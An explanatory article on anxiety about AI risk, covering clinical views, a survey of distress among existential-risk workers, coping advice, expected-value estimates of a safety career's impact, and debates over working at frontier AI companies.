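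Clinicians judge whether worry about AI is an illness mainly by what it does to the person, not by how likely the feared event is. Psychiatrists generally diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried too much about several parts of life, on most days, for at least six months, finds the worry hard to control, and suffers or copes worse because of it. Someone who slept badly for a fortnight after the headlines of September 2026 would not meet these criteria.

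Jenny Matthews, who practises with her husband Justin, used a similar test when she spoke to CBS News. She thought concern about AI was reasonable, and asked when it starts to consume a person's days. Justin described someone who is at dinner with their family but running through catastrophes in their head, and who gradually loses touch with what they care about. CBS News called this kind of worry, about something that hasn't happened yet, "anticipatory anxiety."

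Worry about AI may be worse for people who already have a mental disorder. The mother in New Hampshire has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes recurring unwanted thoughts and an urge to do something to neutralise them. For someone like her, AI may be the latest subject of these thoughts, and treating the disorder may help more than reading more about alignment. Anyone who has begun to think about suicide needs urgent help from a doctor or a crisis line, whatever they believe about AI.

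### Why constant thinking feels safe

The same woman said her mind tricks her into believing that she will somehow be safe if she keeps thinking about the danger. This differs a little from the theory, described earlier, that worrying in words dulls the fear. Worrying seems to her to protect her, so stopping feels reckless.

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-help website Clearer Thinking, described to 80,000 Hours how such a belief survives. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly. People usually become less afraid of something after facing it repeatedly without harm. His friend hasn't, because he constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather, not that it is safe in general.

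Someone who reads every story about AI can fall into the same pattern. When a day ends without a catastrophe, they feel that they have kept watch, and the next day they have to do it again. The reading doesn't make them calmer, even though it looks like facing up to the danger.

Greenberg's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that flying is safe but advanced AI may not be, so a therapist can't cure the fear of AI by teaching the patient that there is nothing to be afraid of. But she added that the checking still doesn't make anybody safer. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, a worrying article only reminds its reader of a danger they already knew about.

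The reply is right for most readers but not all. A policy adviser who misses a new bill may do her job badly. One way to tell useful monitoring from the loop is to ask what the reader would do differently after reading. The adviser would rewrite a briefing, while someone checking a feed at midnight would usually just keep checking it.

Reassurance can also prolong worry. Clinicians at a large American medical centre have warned about people who repeatedly ask a chatbot the same question about a symptom. Each calm answer brings brief relief but strengthens the urge to ask again. A person who asks friends every evening whether AI will really kill everyone is doing much the same thing, and the friends can't honestly give the definite "no" that would end the worry.

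### A survey of people who work on these problems

The best numbers come from a survey by Greenberg's team of people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. He gave the results in the June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Summaries usually give the sample as 80 people, but Greenberg put it at about 60 to 110, depending on the question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45, and most had spent less than ten years in their field.

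Very few respondents seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent ticked six items on a list of possible difficulties.

| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
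| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

In addition, 52% thought their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. If these figures are roughly typical, distress reduces how much the field gets done, as well as making the people in it less happy.

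Among people whose job is to think about catastrophe, the most common complaint is that they can't stop working in the evening. Anxiety comes fifth in the table, behind problems familiar to hospital doctors and junior lawyers, and fear of death comes last. One respondent said that because the need in the world has no limit, no amount of work feels like enough. Another described swinging between frantic effort and deep burnout.

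The survey may overstate distress, because people who find their work distressing have more reason to answer questions about it, or understate it, because people who quit over the work probably weren't there to answer. The published figures also don't separate distress at suffering that is already happening, such as that of somebody who watches footage from slaughterhouses, from dread of an event that may never come.

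Respondents were also more likely to report a difficulty when it appeared on a list. While 22% ticked fear of death, about 9% brought it up when describing their difficulties in their own words. Loneliness and trouble with relationships were ticked by 32% and 28%, but about 13% brought up either one. Many people will agree that they have a problem when they see it listed but wouldn't have thought to mention it, so the high percentages include a good deal of mild trouble.

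The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that this work is harder on people than other demanding work. It also doesn't cover the much larger number of people outside the field who worry about AI.

A separate estimate has circulated with the survey, claiming that mental health problems reduce AI safety organisations' output by 6–7%. Anthropic's Fable 5, an AI model, produced this rough estimate, with a range of about 3% to 13%. The person who published it had only skimmed the model's reasoning, so it shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

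### The subject or the job

Some people who work on AI safety think the subject itself causes the strain. They believe that everyone they love may die, that they might be able to help prevent it, and that few people around them have noticed. A coach who works with them calls this "pre-traumatic stress". The term comes from research on soldiers awaiting deployment, and other writers have since applied it to climate scientists. The coach is reasoning by analogy, and says they know of no study that tests the idea in AI safety workers.

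Sceptics suggest that insecure work causes the distress. AI safety attracts ambitious young people, many of whom rely on short grants and fellowships and have to compete for new ones every few months. Universities have treated junior researchers this way for decades, with unhappy results. The sceptics also point out that people would rather attribute their distress to concern for the world than to a bad contract, because that explanation is more flattering.

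To support this view, one of them used a chatbot to collect figures on early-career academics. The figures come from surveys by the journal Nature of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, a study of 302 Australian PhD students, a study of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, and a meta-analysis covering 15,626 PhD students.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
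|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
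| Loneliness | 32%, including isolation | 24% in Berlin were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

Almost every row compares different things. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is a much lower threshold than having clinically significant symptoms, so the gap between 54% and 17% means very little. The last row is the fairest comparison, and the academics do slightly worse in it.

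Defenders of the first explanation replied that academia is a strange standard because it is notorious for poor mental health. They also argued that AI safety has more money and fewer people competing for each post, so if its workers are just as unhappy, there must be another cause. This second argument holds only if AI safety jobs are secure, and for many newcomers they aren't.

Two groups can be equally unhappy for different reasons, so the similarity between the fields doesn't show what causes the distress. Comparing people within AI safety who have the same beliefs but different contracts would be more informative. If permanent staff slept much better than people living from one fellowship to the next, job insecurity would be the more likely cause. Comparing safety researchers with ordinary machine-learning engineers on similar contracts would test whether beliefs about AI are the cause.

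Both are probably partly true, and they reinforce each other. Someone who believes that the next few years decide everything will find it harder to turn down weekend work or shrug off a rejection. A psychotherapist who treats people in the field describes, with details changed, a graduate who was turned down by every organisation and took an ordinary job to pay his bills. Many graduates have that disappointment, but he also felt that he had failed to help with the most important problem in the world.

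The conviction that causes the stress may also motivate people to change careers and work hard, so removing the conviction to relieve the stress could also reduce their effort. Longer contracts, or managers who don't admire people for working until midnight, would not have that drawback.

### Whether action is the antidote

Activists often say that action is the antidote to anxiety. A long-standing volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, tells every newcomer this. On this view, people feel less afraid once they act on the cause of their fear, because they no longer feel that it is simply happening to them.

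The survey offers some support for this. Greenberg and Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners that some respondents became less anxious once they began working on the problem, and that doing even something small was easier to bear than dread. One question asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, with answers ranging from not at all to a lot. A couple of respondents complained that they couldn't answer that it had made things better, so the survey may overstate how bad the work is for people.

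However, everyone in the survey was already taking action, and 54% of them still reported anxiety or worry. They may have been more anxious before they started, but the survey didn't measure that.

The PauseAI volunteer's story is less simple than the slogan. For about a year from March 2023, the volunteer donated to organisations, helped with projects and campaigned online, but became more and more anxious. That changed after an evening of sobbing in the shower, when the volunteer decided to start a local group and hand out leaflets in the street, despite severe social anxiety. Almost everyone was kind. The volunteer now feels anxious when acting and depressed when not, but the anxiety is about giving presentations and no longer about the end of the world.

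Meeting people face to face apparently brought the volunteer relief after a year of donations and online campaigning had not, but several things changed at once. The volunteer faced a long-standing fear of strangers and found it exaggerated, which is how exposure is supposed to work. The volunteer also had company and could see results. Time had passed too, and the volunteer mentions having done a lot of "processing". Any of these could explain the improvement, and the advice to take action covers all of them without identifying which one matters.

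Research on depression comes closest to offering a mechanism. Depressed people stop doing things they used to value, so they have less to enjoy and become more depressed. In behavioural activation, a therapist has them schedule such activities anyway, without first having to settle whether life has a point. Patients predict how much they will enjoy each activity, then rate their enjoyment afterwards. Greenberg described this as one of the most effective treatments for depression and observed that patients usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted.

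This supports a weaker claim than the activists make. The activities include seeing friends and going for walks, so a person who feels hopeless about AI might get as much from joining a choir as from joining a campaign. The treatment is also for depression, and someone who never takes a break from the subject may benefit more from a calm evening away from it.

Working on these risks can add its own strain. Rodriguez consulted therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risk, and they described a common pattern. Some people feel a high when they first take the ideas seriously, because they have learned something important and found a purpose. They then feel a constant low-grade sense of emergency and, over the years, go through cycles of sprinting and collapse. One of the psychotherapist's cases, with details changed, is an undergraduate who worked harder than he ever had, burned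 out without realising it, and became depressed because he could no longer work on AI safety, which had become the only thing keeping him well.

Rodriguez also traced part of her guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She found it more accurate to think that she was playing a modest part, and that a few extra hours in a week would not decide anything. The same is true of nearly everyone, and thinking this way is also kinder to oneself.

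People who feel better after becoming active are more likely to stay active and recommend it, while people who feel worse because of activism tend to leave quietly. Depression also makes people inactive, so a survey that found inactive people unhappier wouldn't show that inactivity caused their unhappiness. A fairer test would take people who want to join a campaign, let a random half join at once, ask the rest to wait three months, and measure everyone's anxiety before and after the wait. Until someone runs this test, the claim that action helps is plausible for people who feel helpless, but doubtful for people who are already overworking.

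The slogan leaves out an exception in the volunteer's advice. Anyone in an acute crisis, or working in a way they can't sustain, should make getting well their first priority, and others will carry on the work in the meantime.

### What helps with excessive worry

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a standard treatment for anxiety disorders, and many randomised trials support it. It teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that drive their distress, and to change the habits that sustain it. Those trials recruited people with anxiety disorders in general, so using CBT for worry about AI means assuming that this worry responds as other worries do. That assumption is reasonable for changing habits, but one common CBT exercise is a poor fit for worry about AI.

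In that exercise, the therapist asks the patient to consider the evidence. Someone whose friend hasn't replied to a message may think the friend dislikes them, and feel better after listing other explanations. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have studied the risks of AI at length, because the evidence they have already considered is what frightened them. One of the psychotherapist's cases is a woman whose previous therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. She became more anxious because even her therapist didn't understand her.

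A therapist can help with a patient's worry without judging whether the forecast behind it is right. Greenberg recommends a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped to popularise CBT. The patient imagines a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and chooses a setting. Burns had noticed that patients resist when they suspect the therapist wants to turn their fear down to zero, because zero seems wrong to them. Rodriguez had just told Greenberg that great fear seemed proportionate to the truth, but when he asked her to choose a setting, she chose one much closer to zero than her current level.

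Another approach is acceptance, which Greenberg compared to the attitude of a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving with the right treatment. The patient can stop fighting the thought of dying and still follow the treatment. Denial would be worse, because the patient might skip the treatment and the thought would keep coming back. The mother in New Hampshire got relief in a similar way when her therapist reminded her that some things are outside her control and that worrying about them achieves nothing.

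Most of the practical advice is about news. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. For people who need to follow AI closely, he suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, because people who trust their system no longer feel they must keep checking in case they miss something. Scheduled worry time, a CBT technique, uses the same idea. The person puts off each worry until a fixed period later in the day, so they don't have to deal with it immediately.

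Jenny Matthews likewise told CBS News viewers to watch how much they read about AI. Her husband suggested asking whether one wants to look something up out of curiosity about how AI works, which is a good reason, or out of fear, which is a bad one. For moments of panic, she recommended a grounding exercise of naming five things one can see, four one can feel, three one can hear, two one can smell and one that one can taste. The exercise may help someone through a few minutes of panic, but it isn't meant to change what they believe or how they live.

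People who cut down on news need something to do instead. Greenberg thinks they often scroll because they are tired, decide that scrolling is a waste, and try to replace it with work. This fails because they still need rest. A walk or a call to a friend is a better substitute, since it is restful and they are glad of it afterwards.

None of this advice about news is backed by a trial in people who worry about AI. It rests on clinical experience and, in Greenberg's case, on his own habits and a self-improvement book he was promoting in the interview. But anyone can easily test it on themselves for two weeks.

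Finding the right help can be difficult. The coach who wrote about pre-traumatic stress notes that someone worried about AI may need most of a therapy session to explain the background, such as what an AI agent is, before they can talk about how they feel. Friends tend either to need the same explanation or to offer reassurance at once. Some people therefore want a list of therapists who already know the field. However, a different coach has worked with this community for nearly five years and has received only about a dozen enquiries from it outside conferences, of which they took on fewer than half. Therapists may be available, but the people who need them aren't finding them or aren't asking for help.

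Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-support groups based on CBT, has suggested that its programme can give people four to eight more productive hours a week. The estimate is the organisation's own and comes from earlier groups of altruistically minded people in general. Also, people who join such a group when they feel at their worst would often improve somewhat without it.

People don't need a specialist to follow Greenberg's advice, which is to tell sceptical friends and relatives how hard it is to think about frightening things all day. Many of them will never accept that AI might kill everyone, and arguing about it pushes them away, but they may still sympathise. Rodriguez doubted that this would work on all of her own relatives, some of whom might just think she was a bit mad.

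### How some people who expect the worst stay sane

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how he stays sane. As a fiction writer, he regards going mad at the approaching end of the world as a cliché people have absorbed from stories, and he declines to act it out. He also objects to making the end of the world about oneself. He wrote the post only because a colleague, Raymond Arnold, asked him to, and he expected his methods to work for almost nobody else.

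He is probably right about that. Refusing a role may help people who are partly performing their despair, for themselves or for their friends. It helps someone with an anxiety disorder much less, since they would gladly refuse if they could. One reader with excessive anxiety replied that nothing in the post seemed to help with it directly. Still, Yudkowsky has held one of the bleakest views of anyone for many years and reports that he is fine, so the belief alone doesn't have to make a person miserable.

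*a defence of slowness at the end of the world* is gentler. Its author acknowledges that thinking about short timelines has sometimes lifted a low mood and sharpened an appreciation of the world, but plans to live as normal because they consider a normal life enough.

Carrying on as normal also protects people from harmful decisions made out of fear. Another of the psychotherapist's cases is an engineer at a company that researches ageing. He came to believe that AI would soon either kill everyone or cure ageing without human help, so he decided his work was pointless and quit. He then began to wonder whether there was any reason to save money, exercise or floss his teeth. He might have been wrong about both futures, and even if he was right, one of them was a utopia that he would presumably want to reach in good health.

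## How much difference can one person's safety work make, and in which direction?

Rodriguez found it a relief to think she was playing only a modest part in preventing a catastrophe. A modest part can still be worth a career if the catastrophe is large enough. The usual argument for this relies on an action's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

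About 8 billion people are alive today. If someone's work lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million, the expected gain is 8,000 lives, even though the work will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The most cost-effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor would have to give them about $40 million to save that many lives. People who do these calculations call a one-in-a-million change in the probability of extinction a microdoom.

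This way of thinking already affects which jobs people hear about. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced that it would stop advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Because of recent AI models, the manager believed that transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years and that work on it now had a much higher expected impact. The manager conceded that the other fields were still much more tractable, meaning that effort there more reliably produces results, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this.

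A run of powerful new models is evidence that the problem is large and close, but it is much less informative about whether one more person can do anything about it. To judge that, we need to estimate the effect of a single career.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people do AI safety work and that each doubling of the workforce cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 cut the probability by one point. The next one-point cut will take 2,000 more people, and the one after that another 4,000. Economists call these diminishing returns, and we would expect them if the first people in a field take the most promising projects.

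With *N* workers, the total reduction in risk is 0.01 × log₂ *N*. The marginal effect of one more worker, which is what matters to somebody deciding whether to join, is the slope of that curve, 0.01/(*N* × ln 2). For 2,000 workers, this is 0.01/(2,000 × 0.693), or about 7.2 in a million.

The average effect per worker is much larger. Growing from one worker to 2,000 takes about 11 doublings, so the whole workforce cuts the risk by about 11 percentage points, or 55 in a million per worker. Dividing the field's achievements by its headcount therefore overstates what the next recruit adds, in this case by a factor of more than seven.

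If other people would have done nine-tenths of the recruit's work anyway, the estimate falls to 0.72 in a million. The work might also backfire. If it is 70% likely to help and 30% likely to do equal harm, the expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of that amount, or 0.29 in a million, which is still about 2,300 lives.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Net reduction in risk, per million |
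|---|---|
| No change | 0.29 |
| 10,000 workers instead of 2,000 | 0.06 |
| Each doubling cuts risk by 0.1 points instead of 1 | 0.03 |
| Half of the work is counterfactual instead of a tenth | 1.44 |
| 90% likely to help, 10% to harm | 0.58 |
| 50% likely to help, 50% to harm | 0 |
| 40% likely to help, 60% to harm | −0.14 |
| 70% likely to help, but any harm is three times as large | −0.14 |

The value of a doubling has the greatest influence on the size of the result, because nobody has measured it and sensible guesses differ at least tenfold. But only the assumptions about direction can turn a benefit into a harm. They also change the effect of every other factor, since a brilliant and irreplaceable researcher does more damage than a mediocre one if the work turns out to be harmful.

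Someone who is 55% sure that their work helps can quadruple its expected benefit by finding a project they are 70% sure about, a gain that few people could match by working harder.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

A researcher who takes a job may contribute more than the difference between her work and that of the organisation's next choice, whom it will usually hire if she turns the job down. The next choice gives up another job to take this one, and somebody else may fill that. If the last person in the chain would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, the field gains a whole worker when the researcher joins, even though no single post depended on her. Nobody has traced such chains, so the tenth in the example is a guess.

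People also use replaceability to excuse work they think is harmful, on the grounds that many others would gladly do it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects this excuse. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talented people, so one more recruit would help them get more done. And most people think it is wrong to do harm even if someone else would have done it.

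Applicants should judge how replaceable they are by the same standard for safety jobs as for jobs building more powerful models. An applicant can't fairly assume she is irreplaceable at a safety institute but fully replaceable at a company that builds such models, unless she can point to a difference, such as a much longer queue of qualified applicants at the company.

### Other people's estimates

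Amateur estimates have circulated online since at least 2022, and most are higher than the example. The 2023 estimate that popularized the word "microdoom" was based on three simple models, each with an assumed workforce of 350 people and an assumed risk of existential catastrophe from AI above 20%.

| Assumption | Effect of one career, per million |
|---|---|
| Returns diminish, and 100,000 workers would cut risk by 20 points | 49 |
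| Returns stay constant, and growing from 350 to 10,000 workers would cut risk by 10 points | 10 |
| The 350 workers cut risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median worker, 286 on average |

The figure of 286 is ten percentage points divided by 350, so it is an average effect and a poor guide to what a newcomer would add. A 2022 estimate used the same division until a reader objected that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. The first row measures the marginal effect instead. With 2,000 workers rather than 350, its formula gives about 9 in a million, close to the 7.2 in the worked example, but this doesn't confirm either number because both are based on guesses.

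In the third model, the median worker achieves about a ninth of the average. A student who doesn't know how good she will be can reasonably use the average to estimate her own impact, since she might become one of the few who do most of the good. But if she tries seriously for two years and produces nothing that other researchers use, the average is no longer a fair estimate for her.

In 2026 a first-year university student tried to decide whether to do safety research or start a company and give away the profits. With help from Anthropic's Claude, he calculated that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as a donor who gives health charities about $5 million a year. His assumptions, which he meant to be modest, included a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, a 5% relative cut in risk for each doubling of total research effort, and a 30% counterfactual share.

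The student had attributed the 0.75% to a group of skilled forecasters, but one of its members told him that the group's actual figure, from 2022, was 25%. He couldn't remember where 0.75% came from and stopped vouching for his numbers, although the correction would have raised his result roughly thirtyfold. His calculation also counted about 90 billion present and future people, and counting only those alive today would divide the result by eleven. An estimate that can change this much in either direction can't help anyone choose between two careers of roughly similar value.

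### Whether the numbers mean anything

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates literally. Most projects look worse on closer inspection. A surprising estimate built from guesses should therefore change our expectations only a little, and even less when the evidence behind it is weaker.

An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experience suggests that jobs typically differ in how much good they do by a factor of ten either way, while an estimate for AI safety work could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. Suppose also that the estimate puts the good done by a safety job at a thousand times that of a typical job. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best guess after combining them is that the safety job does about four times as much good. Safety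 work still comes out ahead, but a person's talents or a better offer elsewhere could outweigh a difference of that size.

Defenders of the calculations reply that everyone has to guess. A person who becomes an accountant because the effect of safety work is unknowable has still acted as if that effect were small. This is a fair point, and writing the guesses down shows which ones matter, but it doesn't make the final figure trustworthy.

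Another objection is that the argument relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous reward. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an unimaginable reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today, and however little you believe him, he can always raise the reward until handing it over has the higher expected value. Some versions of the case for AI safety look like this. In the 2023 model, a typical researcher's work is worth about 10²² lives per second if one counts 10³⁶ people who might eventually live in the galaxy. Taken seriously, that figure would rule out even a short break from work.

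The argument for safety work doesn't depend on those future people, however. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed don't consider the danger tiny. Their median estimate was 5% in the 2023 round and 10% in the latest one. If a few thousand people together could lower it by several percentage points, their combined effect would be substantial even though each person's share of the work is small.

Voting is similar. Suppose a million people vote for mayor, and the winning margin is equally likely to be any number up to 100,000 votes either way. One vote then has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the result. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of a million residents, the vote has an expected value of about $500. That is a good return on half an hour, and few people would call it a case of Pascal's mugging.

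But a voter knows which candidate her vote will help, and officials count it like every other vote. A safety researcher may spend ten years on an approach that fails or makes things worse. The comparison with voting therefore answers the objection that one person is too small to matter, but not the objection that nobody can tell whether her work will help or do harm.

Others doubt that the size of the workforce matters much, because a few companies and governments will decide what happens. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies from 11 experts, thinks the outcome depends mainly on the first two to five laboratories to develop transformative AI. Those laboratories would need to trust one another and the public enough to agree on rules, and to stop smaller laboratories from doing something rash. On this view, a thousand papers by outsiders will achieve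 nothing unless the leading laboratories use them.

People in those laboratories can still be persuaded, and the laboratories copy one another. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments meant to tighten as its models became more powerful. According to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies the next year. If a few organisations decide the outcome, a few well-placed people matter much more than the worked example implies, and most others matter less.

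### How safety work can make things worse

A critic of the student's estimate thought its biggest omission was the possibility of doing harm. The critic advised that nobody should start a safety career without a theory of why earlier safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

The best-known example of safety work that may also increase risk is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique because it makes models follow their users' intentions more closely, but it also makes the models more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the remaining dangers, but guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk overall.

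Whether that guess is right depends on how much a week before AGI is worth compared with a week of alignment research. Suppose a project advances alignment research by two weeks but brings AGI forward by one. The project is worthwhile if losing a week does as much harm as a week of alignment research does good, but harmful if losing a week does three times as much. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and much of the disagreement about particular projects is about what it is.

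One expert in *Anonymous advice* argued that losing time is very harmful because some problems can't be hurried. In the expert's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity can survive for only five years after AGI arrives. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem, so researchers need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If AGI arrives after eight years instead, they will have solved only nine-tenths of the problem when the five years end.

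Some people argue that losing time now does little harm, or even helps. If AI research slows while chips keep getting more plentiful, developers may later apply far more computing power at once, and progress could jump. People would then have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, gave this argument some weight in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had less patience with people who claim both that alignment research must wait for more capable models and that it is already going well.

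Another expert in the collection distinguished between two ways of improving a model. Training it to follow instructions makes it more useful without much improving its understanding of the world. Many researchers consider that understanding the main source of danger, and making large models more efficient to train does improve it. A student who builds a medical application or tries to break a chatbot's safeguards is therefore doing something very different from an engineer who makes the next large model cheaper to train, although people may describe all three as "working on AI".

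Researchers can also mistake general progress for progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, with the models' general capability. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and proposed that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress doesn't already achieve.

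The tested models are now long out of date, so the exact relationships may have changed, but researchers can still use the reasoning to check a project's value. If a project improves a safety score that the next model would have improved anyway, its counterfactual effect is close to zero. A more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a score that rises with capability still has some value, but it isn't evidence that safety is keeping up with the danger.

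Even real improvements in safety can backfire. An expert who contributed to *Anonymous advice* warned that a successful fix might hide signs of later, more serious problems, or encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have considered too risky. Minor accidents may also prompt governments to act, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. A researcher who prevents them all could leave the world less prepared for a major one. But accidents hurt people, and nobody should allow them in the hope of prompting action. It is safer to publish what went wrong as well as how to fix it.

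Safety researchers can also do harm by being too reassuring. They have reasons to speak well of their field, colleagues and employers, and politicians may conclude that the problem is being handled well. People who warn about the danger may also add to it. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about AI, has suggested that concern about existential risk helped lead to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI in general.

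None of this shows that safety work does more harm than good on average. Most of the ways it can do harm involve publishing something that makes models more powerful or more profitable, or making a dangerous product look safe. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour and reports the results openly avoids much of that risk. So does someone who protects models from theft, which 80,000 Hours considers beneficial even at an irresponsible company.

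### Whether to work at an AI company

The leading AI companies employ many safety researchers, and they are also the organisations most likely to build something dangerous. A researcher there can work on both safety and capabilities over a career. In *AI*, a post of practical advice for worried readers, Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help end up working mainly on capabilities by default. He gave no figures, and the claim is hard to check because nobody records people's intentions.

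Safety staff can strengthen a company without working on its products. When the safety researcher Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a visible commitment to safety might become a growing advantage in hiring. AI companies had reportedly paid experienced researchers as much as $10 million. A respected safety team may attract engineers who then build more powerful models. Staff also gain some leverage, since a company that neglects safety may lose them to a rival.

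In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz accepted that people could reasonably take a safety job at an AI lab if they had checked that its safety work was real and wouldn't turn into capabilities work. He objected to people who fear extinction taking any other job at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain experience or be a good influence. He thought only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities, and advised, "Do not be one of those people." He made a partial exception for Anthropic if people investigated it themselves and would quit as soon as it asked them to do something harmful.

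He also doubted the usual reason for taking such jobs, which is to build career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later). People can learn to work with AI at many companies that don't build the most powerful models. And he thought that people change when they spend several years pursuing status inside an organisation, so by the time they have influence, they may no longer want to use it as they planned.

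His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that 80,000 Hours considers the question complicated, and that advisers who usually agree with one another are "all across the map" on it. The replies in *Anonymous advice* support what he said. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whom it knew to hold a range of views, and 11 answered, so we can't infer what experts in general think from how many took each side, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

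Those most opposed thought nobody had a workable plan for surviving AGI, so anything that brought it closer was indefensible. One advised readers to find a company that doesn't advance the state of the art, and not to work at all if the alternative was contributing to humanity's destruction. Another pointed out that a few top researchers are responsible for much of the progress in AI, so when one of them chooses safety work over capabilities work, they help both by advancing safety and by slowing capabilities.

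Those in favour thought that an ordinary recruit makes little difference to the speed of AI progress. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. Someone who learned the field from the inside could later do enough good to outweigh that small effect, for example by shaping how a company makes decisions.

How much one recruit adds to capabilities work depends on which group one counts. Most people who publish at NeurIPS are not building the largest models, and if Mowshowitz is right that a thousand or so people do the most dangerous work, one recruit is a much larger share of that group. The argument that one recruit adds too little to matter also counts against safety work. If one person in 6,000 makes little difference, it is hard to see why one in 2,000 should make a large one. Supporters must also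 claim that safety has had so much less money and attention that an additional person achieves more there. That is plausible, but it is a reason to do safety work, and only indirectly a reason to spend years on capabilities first.

People on both sides worried about how the job would change the person. One expert would not be surprised if someone joined a laboratory to learn, made friends there, and came to believe that the risk was overblown without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This expert favoured building skills in a job that advances AI capabilities only if the person kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks. The expert thought joining to lobby for safety made sense only in a very senior role.

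80,000 Hours' own advice lies between these positions. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that the organisation revised its guidance because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about jobs at these companies. The revised guidance recommends some roles in safety research, governance and security. It recommends against most others, including sales, marketing and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. 80,000 Hours' job board likewise lists only safety, policy and security vacancies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

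Critics say this advice is too permissive. Some have asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing even safety jobs at OpenAI, arguing that a typical recruit lacks the political skill to keep their work from mainly serving the company's products. 80,000 Hours also has ties to the industry, which it discloses. Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. He now works at Anthropic and argues that if it slowed down alone, rivals who don't believe in the risks would welcome the better chance of winning.

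In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to take a job at Anthropic helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He doubted that this was the most important problem, because better instructions won't make an AI safe if it ignores them. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because he felt worse about the situation when he imagined it without the company, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

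Carlsmith didn't consider it decisive whether the world would be better without Anthropic, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. This is the difference between average and marginal effects again. The question about Anthropic covers several thousand jobs, while he had to decide about one. But only some jobs can do good at a company that does harm. A researcher who studies deception in AI systems may reduce the risk whatever her employer does, whereas a salesperson helps the company as a whole and does good only if the company does.

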